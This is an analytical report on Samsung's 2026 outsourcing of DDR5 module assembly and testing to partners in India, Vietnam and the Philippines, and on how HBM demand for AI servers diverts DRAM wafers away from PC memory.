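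Samsung will also spread the equipment spending over time. It announced the 46 trillion won plan in July, but that same month Wang put the cost of the Onyang expansion at 1.3 trillion won, less than the present construction budget alone. The lower figure may have covered an early part of the work. Either way, the 46 trillion won total is not a measure of the equipment Samsung could have running in 2026 or 2027.

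### Where the space will come from before June 2028

When the outsourcing reports appeared in September 2026, Samsung's new line was still about 21 months away. Even then, capacity will increase gradually because Samsung is installing the equipment in stages. Until June 2028, Samsung can package more HBM only at its existing plants, by improving yields, using faster machines or converting space that other products use.

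By October 2026, Samsung had finished negotiating its HBM supply volumes for 2027, and customers were asking for more, according to Lee. The company expected shortages to continue through 2028. It therefore has commitments to meet well before the new line can help, and it cannot assemble DDR5 in a packaging hall that it is using for HBM in 2027.

Sean argues that Samsung has plenty of memory chips for HBM but too little room to stack and test them. The conversions at Cheonan and the rush to build at Onyang suggest that packaging space is scarce, but it may not be the only limit, since HBM also needs a large supply of DRAM wafers.

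Outsourcing conventional work is one of the quickest ways for Samsung to free space. SFA Semicon already has plants and trained staff, while Samsung's new building will take almost two years. Overseas testing will help only gradually, because the Vietnamese plant will start operating in phases from 2027, according to 신.

The outsourced DDR5 work may not return to Samsung when the fifth line opens. Samsung describes Onyang's future in terms of HBM, and by then its partners will have had time to expand and gain experience with DDR5. Samsung is lending SFA Semicon the machines, so it could ask for them back if demand for HBM collapsed. Otherwise, the new line is more likely to add room for HBM than to bring DDR5 work back.

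## The companies in India, Vietnam and the Philippines that take on the work

The three companies taking on more of Samsung's DDR5 work are South Korean, with plants in India, Vietnam and the Philippines. All three had worked for Samsung before 2026. Dreamtech supplied parts for its phones, Hanyang Digitech made memory modules for it, and SFA Semicon's Philippine plant had processed its memory chips since about 2011.

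### Dreamtech in India

Dreamtech began in 1998 and grew by making small circuit-board modules for phones and smartwatches. It started making fingerprint-sensor modules in 2012 and supplying them for Samsung phones in 2016, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Dreamtech to expand into India's semiconductor modules*. Samsung's *Supplier List 2023* includes Dreamtech, so the company was an established Samsung supplier before it made any memory modules in India.

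In June 2024, Dreamtech opened a factory in Greater Noida, an industrial city near New Delhi. KED Global reported that the factory cost 85.1 billion won (about 61.5 million US dollars) and is 27 kilometres from Samsung's Indian subsidiary. At first it made phone components for Samsung's Indian production. DRAM modules and SSDs were new products for Dreamtech. Its chief executive, Park Chan-hong, said in mid-2024 that the factory had begun making memory products for Samsung's chip division some months ahead of schedule. Park may have been referring to trial production.

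About 40% of Dreamtech's investment in its Indian subsidiary went to the memory line. KED Global reports a total investment of 85.1 billion won, which would put the memory line's share at about 34 billion won. The factory assembles the chips it receives into modules, tests the modules and supplies them to Samsung.

Dreamtech announced an expansion in July 2026. *DREAMTECH Makes a Bold Move in the Semiconductor Sector* (Kweon, 2026) reported that the company would spend 25.4 billion won (roughly 19 million dollars) on more module lines at its Indian plant and on supporting utilities and computer systems. Dreamtech aimed to complete the lines by September. It also created a semiconductor division and hired a former Samsung executive, Lee Sang-jae, to run it. Lee had worked on design and test technology in Samsung's DRAM laboratory and on quality in its packaging business.

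Ubergizmo reported in September that Dreamtech was converting its "Noida Plant 1" into a dedicated memory module site with an annual capacity of more than 50 million units. Plant 1 is probably the factory that opened in 2024. If so, Dreamtech has changed its plans for the building, because in 2024 it expected the ratio of phone module revenue to memory revenue to be about 60 to 40.

### What the 50 million units probably are

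Ubergizmo does not define "units", and Kweon's report of the July announcement gives no output target to compare with the 50 million.

Chip companies and governments use the word "unit" loosely. The India Semiconductor Mission, a government programme, lists Micron's plant in Gujarat, India, at 1,352 million units a year, counting chips, modules and SSDs together. In 2016, the company that then ran SFA Semicon's Philippine plant forecast 130 million units for one quarter. The Philippine news site Rappler reported that these included DRAM modules, separate chips and memory cards. A module can carry eight or more chips, so a count of chips may be many times larger than a count of modules.

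Dreamtech's units are probably finished modules, perhaps with some SSDs, because its factory receives chips that are already packaged. Making 50 million modules a year is also feasible. Each of the fast lines that STEC installed in Malaysia could make nearly 70,000 modules a week, or about 3.6 million a year, so Dreamtech would need about 14 of them. With lines as slow as V-Color's, it would need more than 80, even if they ran day and night and each board was a single module.

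The 50 million figure is a capacity target and does not measure Samsung's orders. It presumably includes Dreamtech's capacity before the expansion, in which case the increase is smaller than 50 million.

### Hanyang Digitech in Vietnam

Hanyang Digitech has more experience with memory modules than Dreamtech. According to its profile on Komachine, the company makes modules for servers and desktop PCs in collaboration with Samsung, which shares manufacturing technology with it. Hanyang Digitech set up its Vietnamese subsidiary in 2019 to mass-produce both kinds. It can also make SSDs.

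Hanyang Digitech has moved from mainly PC modules towards high-capacity server modules, including DDR5 modules of up to 64 gigabytes. Samsung's request for more output could therefore lead to more server memory from Vietnam but little extra for PCs. The company could presumably still make PC modules if Samsung ordered them.

Ubergizmo reported that Hanyang Digitech had allocated over 31.5 billion won (roughly 24 million dollars) in the first half of 2026 to automating its process and raising assembly output. The report gave no output figure or completion date. Automation can make a line faster without adding floor space, but a company may also automate to save labour or reduce handling damage, so it is hard to estimate from the spending how many more modules the plant can make.

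### SFA Semicon in the Philippines

SFA Semicon's Philippine plant is in the Clark Freeport Zone, about 80 kilometres north of Manila. It was formerly Phoenix Semiconductor Philippines, according to a company profile on the recruitment site Jobstreet. Inquirer's *Semiconductor company braces for exciting future of industry* (2014) reports that Phoenix belonged to STS Semiconductor, a South Korean company that had split from Samsung in the late 1990s.

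By 2014, the plant was making 60 million memory chips a month, mainly for desktop computers, laptops and servers. It had a six-year supply contract with Samsung until 2017, as Rivera reported in *Phoenix Semiconductor to turn PHL factory into Southeast Asia flagship post IPO*. Samsung was its only customer. The plant also made modules for PCs and notebooks, and the company had moved some of its facilities there from China because labour was cheaper, according to Philstar (2014).

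The plant's test work may grow quickly as the machines from Onyang arrive. Shin cites the SK Securities analyst Lee Dong-ju, who put the Philippine subsidiary's test revenue at about 2 billion won in August 2026 and expected it to reach 17 billion won a month in the second quarter of 2027, when the second phase of construction is due to finish.

Lee expected the subsidiary's test capacity to be worth 20 billion won a month in 2027 and 30 billion won a month in 2028, which would leave room for more orders. These figures measure sales and do not translate directly into numbers of chips, because a server chip that needs a long test may bring in more money than several simpler ones.

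Lee also forecast that the new DDR5 work would add more than 120 billion won to SFA Semicon's revenue in 2027. That is about 17% of the company's record revenue of 699.4 billion won, set in 2022.

### How much work was already outside Samsung

Samsung has used outside module makers since at least 2014, when the Philippine plant was already making PC modules. Hanyang Digitech added its Vietnamese subsidiary in 2019, and Dreamtech followed in 2024. The September 2026 reports therefore concern an expansion of an existing practice.

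The earlier work was also large. Rivera reported 60 million chips a month, which would have been enough for 90 million eight-chip modules a year. Those chips each held much less data than a DDR5 chip, and some went into server modules with more than eight chips. The figure still suggests that more than a decade ago, Samsung was outsourcing chip work for tens of millions of modules a year.

The share of Samsung's total that this represented is less clear. Rappler reported in 2016 that the Philippine plant served 25% of Samsung's "requirements", without specifying which. Samsung buys too many kinds of parts and services for the figure to cover all of them, so it may refer to the packaging and testing of certain memory products. The figure is also ten years old, so it can't be used to determine what share of modules came from outside companies just before the 2026 expansion.

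The work still seems to have been important to SFA Semicon in 2025, when server and PC products brought in 60% of its revenue, according to Shin. Asia Business Daily's *SFA Semiconductor Holds Core Flip-Chip Technology* lists Micron and SK hynix as customers alongside Samsung, so the 60% does not measure Samsung's orders alone.

### Who owns the chips and pays for the machines

A memory maker can hire an assembler in two main ways. In a consignment contract, the memory maker usually keeps ownership of the chips and pays the assembler a fee for each finished module. In the other arrangement, the assembler buys the chips and sells the finished modules back at a price that includes the cost of the chips. Consignment makes more sense when chips are scarce and expensive, because the assembler does not have to borrow money to buy them and the memory maker decides where every module goes.

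Dreamtech's arrangement resembles consignment, since it receives the chips and supplies the finished modules to Samsung. Its early sales targets also suggest that Samsung pays it a fee. In 2024, Dreamtech hoped for annual sales of 100 billion won from the Indian factory. If memory brought in 40% of that, or 40 billion won, and those sales had to include 40,000 won of DRAM per module, they would cover at most a million modules a year, far fewer than a single fast line can assemble. The DRAM price is only an illustration, but DRAM would have to be extremely cheap for the sales target to include it.

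If Samsung owns the chips throughout assembly, the assemblers have no DRAM of their own to sell to PC makers. They can offer Samsung faster assembly, but Samsung still decides whether its chips go into server or PC modules.

SFA Semicon has machines on loan from Samsung, while Dreamtech and Hanyang Digitech are paying for their own module lines, which cost less than chip testing and packaging equipment.

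Borrowing the machines reduces SFA Semicon's financial risk, because it does not have to pay for them or record depreciation on them. Lee expected this to help the company return to profit. But SFA Semicon may need Samsung's permission to use the machines for other customers.

Assembly contracts also usually set a minimum yield. The assembler pays for some or all of the chips it ruins beyond an agreed allowance, and the memory maker remains responsible for faults that were already in the chips. The two companies may need detailed test records to settle which one caused a failure. Samsung is not known to have disclosed how it divides these costs with its partners, what fees it pays them or whether it guarantees a minimum volume of orders. A customer who buys a faulty Samsung module would normally go to Samsung first, whichever company assembled it.

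### Samsung's own test plant in Thai Nguyen

Samsung is also building a chip-testing plant in Thai Nguyen province, about 60 kilometres north of Hanoi. Some coverage mentioned the plant alongside the outsourcing, but Samsung will own and run it and will use it to test packaged chips, not assemble modules.

Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung plans $1.5 billion chip testing plant in Vietnam, document shows* (2026) drew on a proposal that Samsung sent to the Vietnamese authorities in April. Samsung planned to spend 39 trillion dong ($1.5 billion) and start operations in November 2027. Construction had begun by May. The proposal also included a possible second factory, for which Samsung would reinvest up to about $2.5 billion of any profits from the first.

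The plant costs about 35 times as much as the Dreamtech and Hanyang Digitech investments combined. The comparison is not exact, because those two companies are expanding existing plants, but it is consistent with module assembly being much cheaper to expand than chip testing.

Reuters reported that the plant would focus on "legacy" chips. Ubergizmo named DDR4, a low-power version of DDR4 for phones, and flash memory. If that is right, the plant will not test the DDR5 chips on the modules that Samsung's partners assemble. It could still help indirectly by taking over the testing of older products from Samsung's other plants.

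The document gives a planned capacity of 153.3 billion gigabits of DRAM a year, enough for about 1.2 billion 16-gigabyte modules. That seems a huge amount for older types of DRAM alone. Samsung may be using "legacy" to mean most memory other than HBM, or the figure may be the most the machines could handle under ideal conditions. Samsung declined to comment to Reuters.

### What Samsung gains from using outside plants

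Speed is the clearest advantage. Dreamtech planned to finish its new lines about two months after announcing them, because it already had a factory, staff and a module business.

| Plant | Work | When the new capacity is due |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamtech, India | DDR5 module assembly | lines complete by September 2026 |
| SFA Semicon, South Korea | DDR5 chip packaging | mass production from the fourth quarter of 2026 |
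| SFA Semicon, Philippines | DDR5 chip testing | second building phase complete in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Samsung, Thai Nguyen | testing of older memory chips | November 2027 |
| Samsung, Onyang | HBM packaging | June 2028 |

The table omits Hanyang Digitech because it has no reported completion date. The other dates are plans or forecasts, and after installing new machines, a factory still has to train workers and get the machines running well. Even so, the partners are several months to nearly two years ahead of Samsung's own new buildings.

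Lower wages probably save Samsung money too. The OECD links the growth of the Philippine chip industry to competitive labour costs and a skilled, English-speaking workforce. Low wages matter less on a highly automated module line than in jobs such as loading test stations, inspecting boards and repairing faults. The saving is also smaller than the wage difference, because Samsung has to pay its partners' fees and ship chips to them.

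Using plants in several countries also lets Samsung move some orders if a strike, flood or power failure closes one of them. Dreamtech and Hanyang Digitech assemble modules, and SFA Semicon's Philippine plant can too. The protection is partial because Samsung's DRAM chips come from its factories in South Korea, and a problem there would leave all three assemblers short of work.

### Quality, tariffs and dependence on Samsung

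Samsung has less direct control over quality in plants it does not run. Dreamtech may face the greatest difficulty because it is expanding quickly after only about two years in memory modules. Its choice of Lee Sang-jae, who has experience in DRAM testing and packaging quality, suggests that it takes the problem seriously. According to Kweon, Dreamtech was still testing the quality of important products with customers around the world in July and preparing its SSDs for certification. Large buyers often have to approve a product from a new line before they accept it in quantity, so new lines may not run at full capacity until some time after they are ready.

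Hanyang Digitech and SFA Semicon have longer records, which reduces the risk. Komachine reports that Hanyang Digitech has won several partner awards from Samsung's chip division. The awards do not measure module failures, but Samsung would be unlikely to keep giving them to a supplier with serious quality problems.

Tariffs are harder to predict. South Korea, India, Vietnam, the Philippines and the United States all belong to the Information Technology Agreement, a World Trade Organization deal that removed ordinary import duties on most chips and computer parts. But a government can still impose special duties, for example on grounds of national security, and set different rates for different countries.

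Those rates depend on a product's official country of origin. Customs authorities usually go by the last country where the product changed substantially, but they do not all agree on whether soldering finished chips to a board is a big enough change. If an importing country treats a module assembled in India as Indian, Samsung could pay more or less duty than on a module from South Korea. Moving the assembly does not affect the duty if the importing country goes by where the chips were made.

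A new US duty on Indian electronics could particularly affect Dreamtech, which was preparing to supply products for AI data centres and servers to large customers in the Americas. The duty could make its modules less attractive even if the factory performed well. Samsung could shift some orders to Vietnam or the Philippines if the plants there had spare capacity and the duties on those countries were lower.

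The partners also depend heavily on Samsung. In 2014, the Philippine plant's owner planned a $172 million expansion that would let it serve other customers, with Samsung's consent. Two years later, Samsung was still its only customer.

A long relationship has not guaranteed steady orders either. SFA Semicon had a record year in 2022, then slumped because its major customers were late to enter the DDR5 and HBM3 markets, which delayed their outsourcing of ordinary memory. Its Philippine subsidiary had little room to absorb such a setback. Figures on the investor site Simply Wall St, dated September 2024, show that the subsidiary lost $9.8 million on revenue of $196.0 million, with direct costs alone using up about 97% of revenue.

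Dreamtech has a similar problem, because Samsung is a key customer for both its phone parts and its memory modules. If demand for memory fell sharply, Samsung could reduce its orders, while Dreamtech and Hanyang Digitech would still own the production lines they had paid for. They could look for other customers, but those customers would have to supply the DRAM, and few have chips to spare during a shortage.

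## How AI demand takes memory chips away from PCs

A contractor in India or Vietnam can assemble more DDR5 modules only if Samsung sends it more DRAM chips, and Samsung had little spare capacity to make them in 2026. Its memory lines ran for 100% of the available time from January to September, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026), an account of the company's quarterly report. Samsung therefore has to take wafers from one product to make more of another, at least until its new DRAM lines open.

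AI demand reduces the supply of memory chips for PCs in two ways. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI uses wafers that could have been used for DDR5, and AI servers also need large amounts of DDR5.

### How much DDR5 an HBM stack displaces

A gigabyte of HBM takes up more wafer area than a gigabyte of DDR5. Micron estimated about three times as much for an earlier generation of HBM. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026) gave the same figure in September 2026, citing the Chinese trade site ijiwei. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gave a range of three to four times as much. Three times is a reasonable working figure, though it may be slightly low for HBM4.

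Suppose a factory makes DDR5 on 100 wafers and gets one unit of memory from each. If it moves 10 wafers to HBM, its DDR5 output falls to 90 units and the 10 wafers yield only about 3.3 units of HBM, for a total of about 93.3 units. This assumes that each unit of HBM displaces three units of DDR5. If it displaced four, the 10 wafers would yield 2.5 units of HBM.

At that ratio, a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack uses about as much wafer area as 108 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for almost seven 16-gigabyte desktop modules.

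Part of the reason is die size. An HBM die needs space for its through-silicon vias and the circuits that drive its many connections. This area stores no data, and it means fewer dies fit on a wafer than if each held only what a DDR5 chip needs.

The other part is waste, because some dies crack or warp during thinning and a bad bond can ruin a whole stack. But at a 99% success rate for each bonding step, a factory loses only about 11% of its 12-die stacks, so larger dies and losses before bonding probably explain more of the ratio than bonding does. As a hypothetical example, if an HBM die needed twice the area of a DDR5 die with the same capacity, and only two-thirds as much of the silicon ended up in working products, the ratio would be 2 ÷ ⅔, or three to one.

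The base die at the bottom of the stack adds little to the competition for DRAM wafers, because Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies with a 4-nanometre process in its foundry business, which makes processors and other logic chips.

Later generations of HBM will probably need even more factory capacity. Samsung said on its third-quarter earnings call that the dies for HBM4E and HBM5, the next two generations, would be larger and need more metal wiring steps (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Fewer of the larger dies fit on each wafer, and the extra wiring steps keep each wafer in the factory longer. The three-to-one ratio does not include that extra time.

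### HBM's share of DRAM wafers

According to Reuters, Kim Taewoo, an executive vice president at Samsung, said in September 2026 that HBM would take nearly 30% of the DRAM industry's wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20%. Kim added that expanding HBM could limit the supply of conventional memory.

The table shows the effect of that change, assuming that the industry had 100 wafers in both years, the ratio was three to one, and each wafer of conventional DRAM yielded one unit of memory.

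| | HBM takes 20 wafers | HBM takes 30 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM made | 80 units | 70 units |
| HBM made | 6.7 units | 10 units |
| All DRAM made | 86.7 units | 80 units |
| HBM's share of all DRAM made | 8% | 12.5% |

In the table, conventional DRAM output falls by an eighth. To avoid that, the industry would have to increase its total wafer capacity by about 14% or use newer production processes to get more memory from each wafer. It is doing some of both, so output should fall by less than this and may even rise.

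金融界's *三星高管预计HBM明年将占DRAM全球产能近三成，称或限制传统DRAM供应* (2026) attributes to TrendForce a forecast that HBM will take about 30% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2027 but provide only about 13% of DRAM by capacity. The forecast is close to the last column, and its figures imply a ratio of about 2.9 to one. This is weak confirmation, because the article appears to be AI-written and TrendForce may have assumed a three-to-one ratio.

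If HBM takes 10 more wafers out of every 100, conventional memory loses 10 wafers, however much HBM each wafer yields. 卜 uses the same figures to argue that a rise in HBM's share from 20% to 30% could reduce conventional supply by two to three times that change, because HBM uses so much wafer area. This counts the extra wafer area twice. The extra area does matter when customers want a fixed amount of HBM, because the more area HBM needs, the more wafers the factory must use to make it.

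Samsung may start processing about 250,000 HBM wafers a month in 2027, up from about 180,000 in 2026, according to an industry estimate reported by the Seoul Economic Daily. The increase of 70,000 is nearly as large as the 80,000 wafers a month that Samsung reportedly freed for other DRAM in December 2025.

### DDR5 for AI servers

An AI server contains ordinary processors as well as AI processors, and the ordinary ones use DDR5 modules. Companies also run some AI work on servers with no AI processors. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may search files, run code and query databases, all of which can use ordinary processors and memory.

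Server and PC modules use the same type of DRAM, so every chip that goes into a server module is one fewer for PCs. A 64-gigabyte server module with the usual error correction contains 80 gigabytes of DRAM, enough for five 16-gigabyte desktop modules.

Cloud companies have become very large buyers of memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that their total capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. By these estimates, their memory spending would more than double in 2027. Much of the increase reflects higher prices, so the amount of memory they buy would grow more slowly.

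A cloud company can also afford to pay more for each module than a PC maker can. If it lacks memory, it may have to leave an unused server sitting with very expensive processors inside. A PC maker has to add the cost of the module to the price of a laptop, and some customers will then keep their old laptops.

### Which product earns more from a wafer

HBM sells for far more per gigabyte than DDR5, but a wafer yields far fewer gigabytes of it. If a wafer yields a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of DDR5, the HBM wafer brings in more revenue only if HBM sells for more than three times as much per gigabyte.

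Sean reports that TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027. For a DDR5 wafer to bring in as much revenue as an HBM wafer, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip would have to sell for about $9 at the 2026 HBM price and almost $20 at the 2027 price. For HBM4 alone, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, which the DDR5 chip would match at about $16 to $29. The DDR5 prices needed to match HBM's profit are lower, because HBM also costs more to stack, package and test.

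Ordinary memory could become as profitable as HBM when its price rises. *Samsung postQ snapshot* (Rupani, 2026) reports that AI-linked demand for memory lifted Samsung's earnings for the first quarter of 2026 well above analysts' expectations, despite some weakness in HBM. That suggests other kinds of memory accounted for much of the strong result. Makers negotiate much of their HBM supply a year ahead but can change most DDR5 prices every quarter, so HBM prices probably took longer to rise when the shortage pushed up DDR5 prices.

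Higher DDR5 prices gave memory makers a reason to produce more of it, but the extra chips did not necessarily go to PC buyers. Makers could sell them to whichever customers paid most, and in 2026 those were mainly server companies. Samsung also could not simply stop making HBM whenever DDR5 was more profitable, because it had promised HBM to customers and wanted their orders for later generations.

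### Contracts that reserve memory for years

Large buyers and memory makers traditionally agree prices one quarter at a time. A long-term supply agreement reserves part of a maker's output for a year or more. *Samsung pushes memory supply deals as demand spreads beyond HBM* (Wang, 2026) reports that by June 2026 data-centre demand was spreading from HBM to server DRAM and storage, and that Samsung was giving such agreements higher priority.

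Samsung said in October that it had signed long-term agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. It aimed to cover 60–70% of its 2030 production capacity with such agreements. Samsung also said that existing customers were asking to extend their agreements by much more than it had expected (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*). Some also wanted more memory during their current agreements, but Samsung had little to spare.

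Other estimates suggest that customers have reserved even more of the output for the next few years:

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, August 2026 | 2027 | DRAM and HBM capacity of all three big makers sold out |
| KB Securities, October 2026 | 2027 | 80% of Samsung's memory output booked |
| Shaik, November 2026 | through 2029 | most of Samsung's memory capacity booked |

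Unnamed industry sources in DIGITIMES's *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (2026) claim that all 2027 memory capacity has sold out. EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026) reports a lower figure from KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage. The two may measure different things, since a maker can allocate its output to customers before they sign binding contracts. The headline of Shaik (2026), *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked*, goes further than the article's summary, which says "most".

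KB Securities estimated that five-year agreements covered 70% of Samsung's planned output of conventional DRAM and flash memory, while separate commitments covered all of its HBM. The remaining 30% of conventional memory may not all be available on the open market, because some buyers will have shorter contracts.

These agreements also keep prices within a set band, according to Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics*, which estimates that they last three years on average. This gives buyers some protection if prices rise further, and Samsung some protection if they collapse. Companies without an agreement have to compete for the uncommitted output at the market price.

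PC makers can sign such agreements too. Samsung said demand for the agreements had spread from data-centre operators to mobile, automotive and network companies. 권 names no PC makers among the customers, although the list may include companies that make both phones and computers. Apple, which makes both, is one of Samsung's five largest customers, alongside Alphabet and Amazon. Small PC brands and companies that sell memory modules to home users are in a weaker position, because they buy less and find it harder to predict their needs several years ahead.

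Prepayment can widen the difference. A customer that pays part of the price in advance helps the chip maker buy equipment and takes on some of the risk that demand will fall. Large cloud companies can afford this, but many PC makers have lower margins and would find it harder to pay for memory a year or more before selling the computers that contain it. Samsung is not known to have disclosed how many of its agreements include prepayments, so it is unclear how much they have influenced its choices.

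### Samsung's third-quarter results

On 29 October 2026, Samsung reported an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) for the third quarter. Its chip business earned 106.5 trillion won of that, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Samsung said it had focused its product mix on AI and increased HBM4 sales.

HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter and made up 60% of all HBM revenue. Samsung believed it had already met its year-end goal of matching its share of the HBM market to its share of the whole DRAM market. It had also sold its entire 2027 HBM supply at its target prices. These results make Samsung less likely to move large numbers of wafers back from HBM to DDR5 in 2027.

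Kim Jaejune, who runs Samsung's memory sales and marketing, said that demand was still growing faster than capacity, according to 东方财富网's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's earnings call. He said Samsung would therefore keep concentrating on AI uses and, in the fourth quarter, raise the shares of its sales that came from HBM, server DRAM and SSDs.

Kim forecast that DRAM would grow by about 15–20% from the third quarter to the fourth. The figure probably refers to the quantity shipped. If so, Samsung could give servers a larger share and still send PC makers as many chips as before, though it did not promise to.

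Kim mentioned PCs only once in the prepared remarks on memory, saying Samsung expected demand for memory in PCs and mobile devices to "adjust" in 2027, which almost certainly means weaken. Kim said the company would adapt its product mix ahead of changes in demand. Samsung's DRAM plans for 2027 were to sell more HBM4, start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of the year and supply servers with DDR5 that runs at 8,000 MT/s or faster.

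The expected fall in PC demand could also free chips for servers. When memory becomes expensive, PC makers may sell fewer computers or put less memory in each one, and then order fewer chips. Samsung can sell those chips to server customers without refusing any PC maker's order. Part of the reduction in memory for PCs therefore comes from buyers' unwillingness to pay higher prices.

Samsung's own consumer business has suffered too. Its phone, television and home appliance division lost 800 billion won in the third quarter, as 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, and the company blamed higher component costs for some of the pressure on the division. If Samsung were using its memory supply to protect consumer devices, its own devices would be an obvious place to start. Memory is only one of the division's costs, so the loss does not rule out some internal help, but it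 makes it less plausible that Samsung is making a special effort to protect other companies' PCs.

Samsung expected the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to continue in 2028. It had good reason to, because a new factory takes years to build, equip and bring into production. Samsung also had an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who fear one are more willing to sign long agreements.

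### SK Hynix and CXMT

DIGITIMES reported in June 2026 that SK Hynix, which became the leading HBM supplier early in the AI boom, was also shifting its focus to general-purpose DRAM and slowing its expansion of HBM4.

That choice strengthens SK Hynix's position in HBM negotiations, according to *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026). When DDR5 earns nearly as much per wafer as HBM, SK Hynix can turn down an HBM order and still make a good profit, so a customer that needs HBM has to offer a higher price. This explanation fits TrendForce's observation, reported by 卜, that the memory makers had taken a harder line in price talks for 2027.

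How much a shift back to DDR5 helps PC buyers depends on who receives the chips. An extra wafer of server DDR5 does not go directly into PCs, though it may ease the shortage a little by supplying a cloud company that would otherwise compete for other chips.

The Chinese company CXMT could provide another source of memory chips. Its share of the world DRAM market passed 7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *함께 가야 멀리 가죠* (안, 2026), an opinion column in ETNews. The column also cites a UBS forecast that CXMT would have about 10% by 2028, and reports that Apple planned to test CXMT's memory in iPhones and MacBooks for the Chinese market.

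Apple's approval would show that CXMT could meet a demanding computer maker's standards, but testing may not lead to orders. CXMT's growth also looks too slow to end the shortage soon. UBS expected it to gain about three percentage points of the market between 2025 and 2028, while HBM may take an extra ten percentage points of DRAM wafers in 2027 alone. This comparison is rough because market share and wafer share are different measures. CXMT may still affect PC supply more than its size suggests if it sells a larger share of its output to PC makers than its Korean and American rivals do.

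### Why the comparison with Micron is misleading

In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory modules and SSDs under its consumer brand, Crucial. It said the decision would help it supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. It planned to keep shipping Crucial products until February 2026.

Samsung was changing where its products were packaged, tested and assembled, and there is no evidence that it planned to stop selling them. Micron's move with Crucial meant giving up a group of customers. Udinmwen compared the two, and one of the headlines on the TechRadar article, "Samsung could follow Micron by outsourcing DDR5 and SSD production", makes it sound as if Micron had handed its production to contractors.

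After Micron's withdrawal, people buying memory for a home PC could no longer get new Crucial modules once shops had sold their stock. By contrast, Samsung modules made at Dreamtech's factory in India would still use Samsung's DRAM, and Samsung could sell them to the same customers as before.

Micron's decision to stop supplying Crucial left home users without a direct supplier, but it did not reduce the total number of DRAM chips. Micron could use those wafers for servers, phones or PC makers, which it still supplied with DRAM.

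Outsourcing also does not reliably show that a company is abandoning consumers. Micron, which has its own plant in Gujarat, is another customer of SFA Semicon, and Samsung was already using outside module makers more than ten years before the shortage.

Samsung and Micron were both making room for customers who pay more, mainly because of AI demand. Micron's higher margin could also tempt Samsung to follow it out of the consumer market. Morningstar estimated in July 2026 that Samsung's memory business had an operating margin of 71%, compared with 80% for Micron. But it attributed Samsung's lower margin to a new pay agreement with its workers' union, not to a weaker mix of products. If that is right, leaving the consumer market would not be enough to close the gap.

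## Whether more module assembly puts more memory into PCs

Samsung's partners can add module assembly lines within months, but a new line increases output only if there are spare tested chips to assemble. Outsourcing can therefore put more memory into PCs only if a shortage of assembly capacity was limiting module production, or soon would have. Samsung would also have to sell some of the extra modules to PC makers.

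### How the scarcest stage limits output

The number of finished modules that Samsung and its partners can make is the smallest of these amounts:

- good DDR5 dies ÷ chips per module
- packaging and test capacity (in chips) ÷ chips per module
- module assembly capacity

Suppose each module needs eight chips. The table shows what happens when a partner adds enough lines to assemble 40 more modules a month.

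| Scarcest stage | Good dies | Packaging and test capacity | Assembly capacity, before → after | Finished modules, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 800 (100 modules) | 960 (120 modules) | 110 → 150 | 100 → 100 |
| Packaging and testing | 960 (120 modules) | 800 (100 modules) | 110 → 150 | 100 → 100 |
| Assembly | 960 (120 modules) | 880 (110 modules) | 100 → 140 | 100 → 110 |

The new lines raise output only where assembly was the bottleneck. Even there, they add 10 modules instead of 40, because packaging and testing then limit output. To use all the new lines, Samsung would also need 160 more good dies and enough packaging and test capacity for another 240 chips.

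A stock of finished chips can hide a shortage for a while, since an assembler can use it to build more modules than the month's chip supply would allow. Once the stock runs out, the supply of new chips limits module output again.

Assembly capacity here means the total at Samsung and its partners. Samsung is removing DDR5 equipment from Onyang, so some of the partners' new capacity may only replace what Samsung gives up. If Samsung cut capacity for 30 modules while its partners added capacity for 40, the total would rise by 10.

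### What 50 million modules would need

Dreamtech's reported target is more than 50 million units a year. If every unit were a PC module with eight 16-gigabit chips, Dreamtech would need more than 400 million chips a year. Kumar (2026), in *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand, Gujarat*, reported that Micron expected its Indian plant to package and test hundreds of millions of chips in 2027. Filling Dreamtech's lines could thus require about as much packaging and testing as a large new plant provides.

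Samsung is not known to publish the number of good DDR5 dies it gets from a wafer, so the number has to be estimated. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. If each die takes up 60 square millimetres, the wafer has room for at most about 1,180 dies. Defects and partial dies at the edge might reduce that to about 1,000 good ones.

Making 400 million chips a year would take 400,000 wafers, or about 33,000 a month, if each wafer yielded 1,000 good dies. It would take about 42,000 wafers a month at 800 good dies per wafer, and about 28,000 at 1,200.

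Samsung's total DRAM output also has to be estimated. If its estimated 180,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026 were 20–30% of its DRAM wafers, Samsung processed 600,000 to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month in total. Dreamtech's 50 million PC modules would then need roughly 4–6% of that total.

Samsung could therefore supply that many chips if it chose to. Making them would take about half of the 70,000 wafers a month that Samsung may add to HBM production in 2027.

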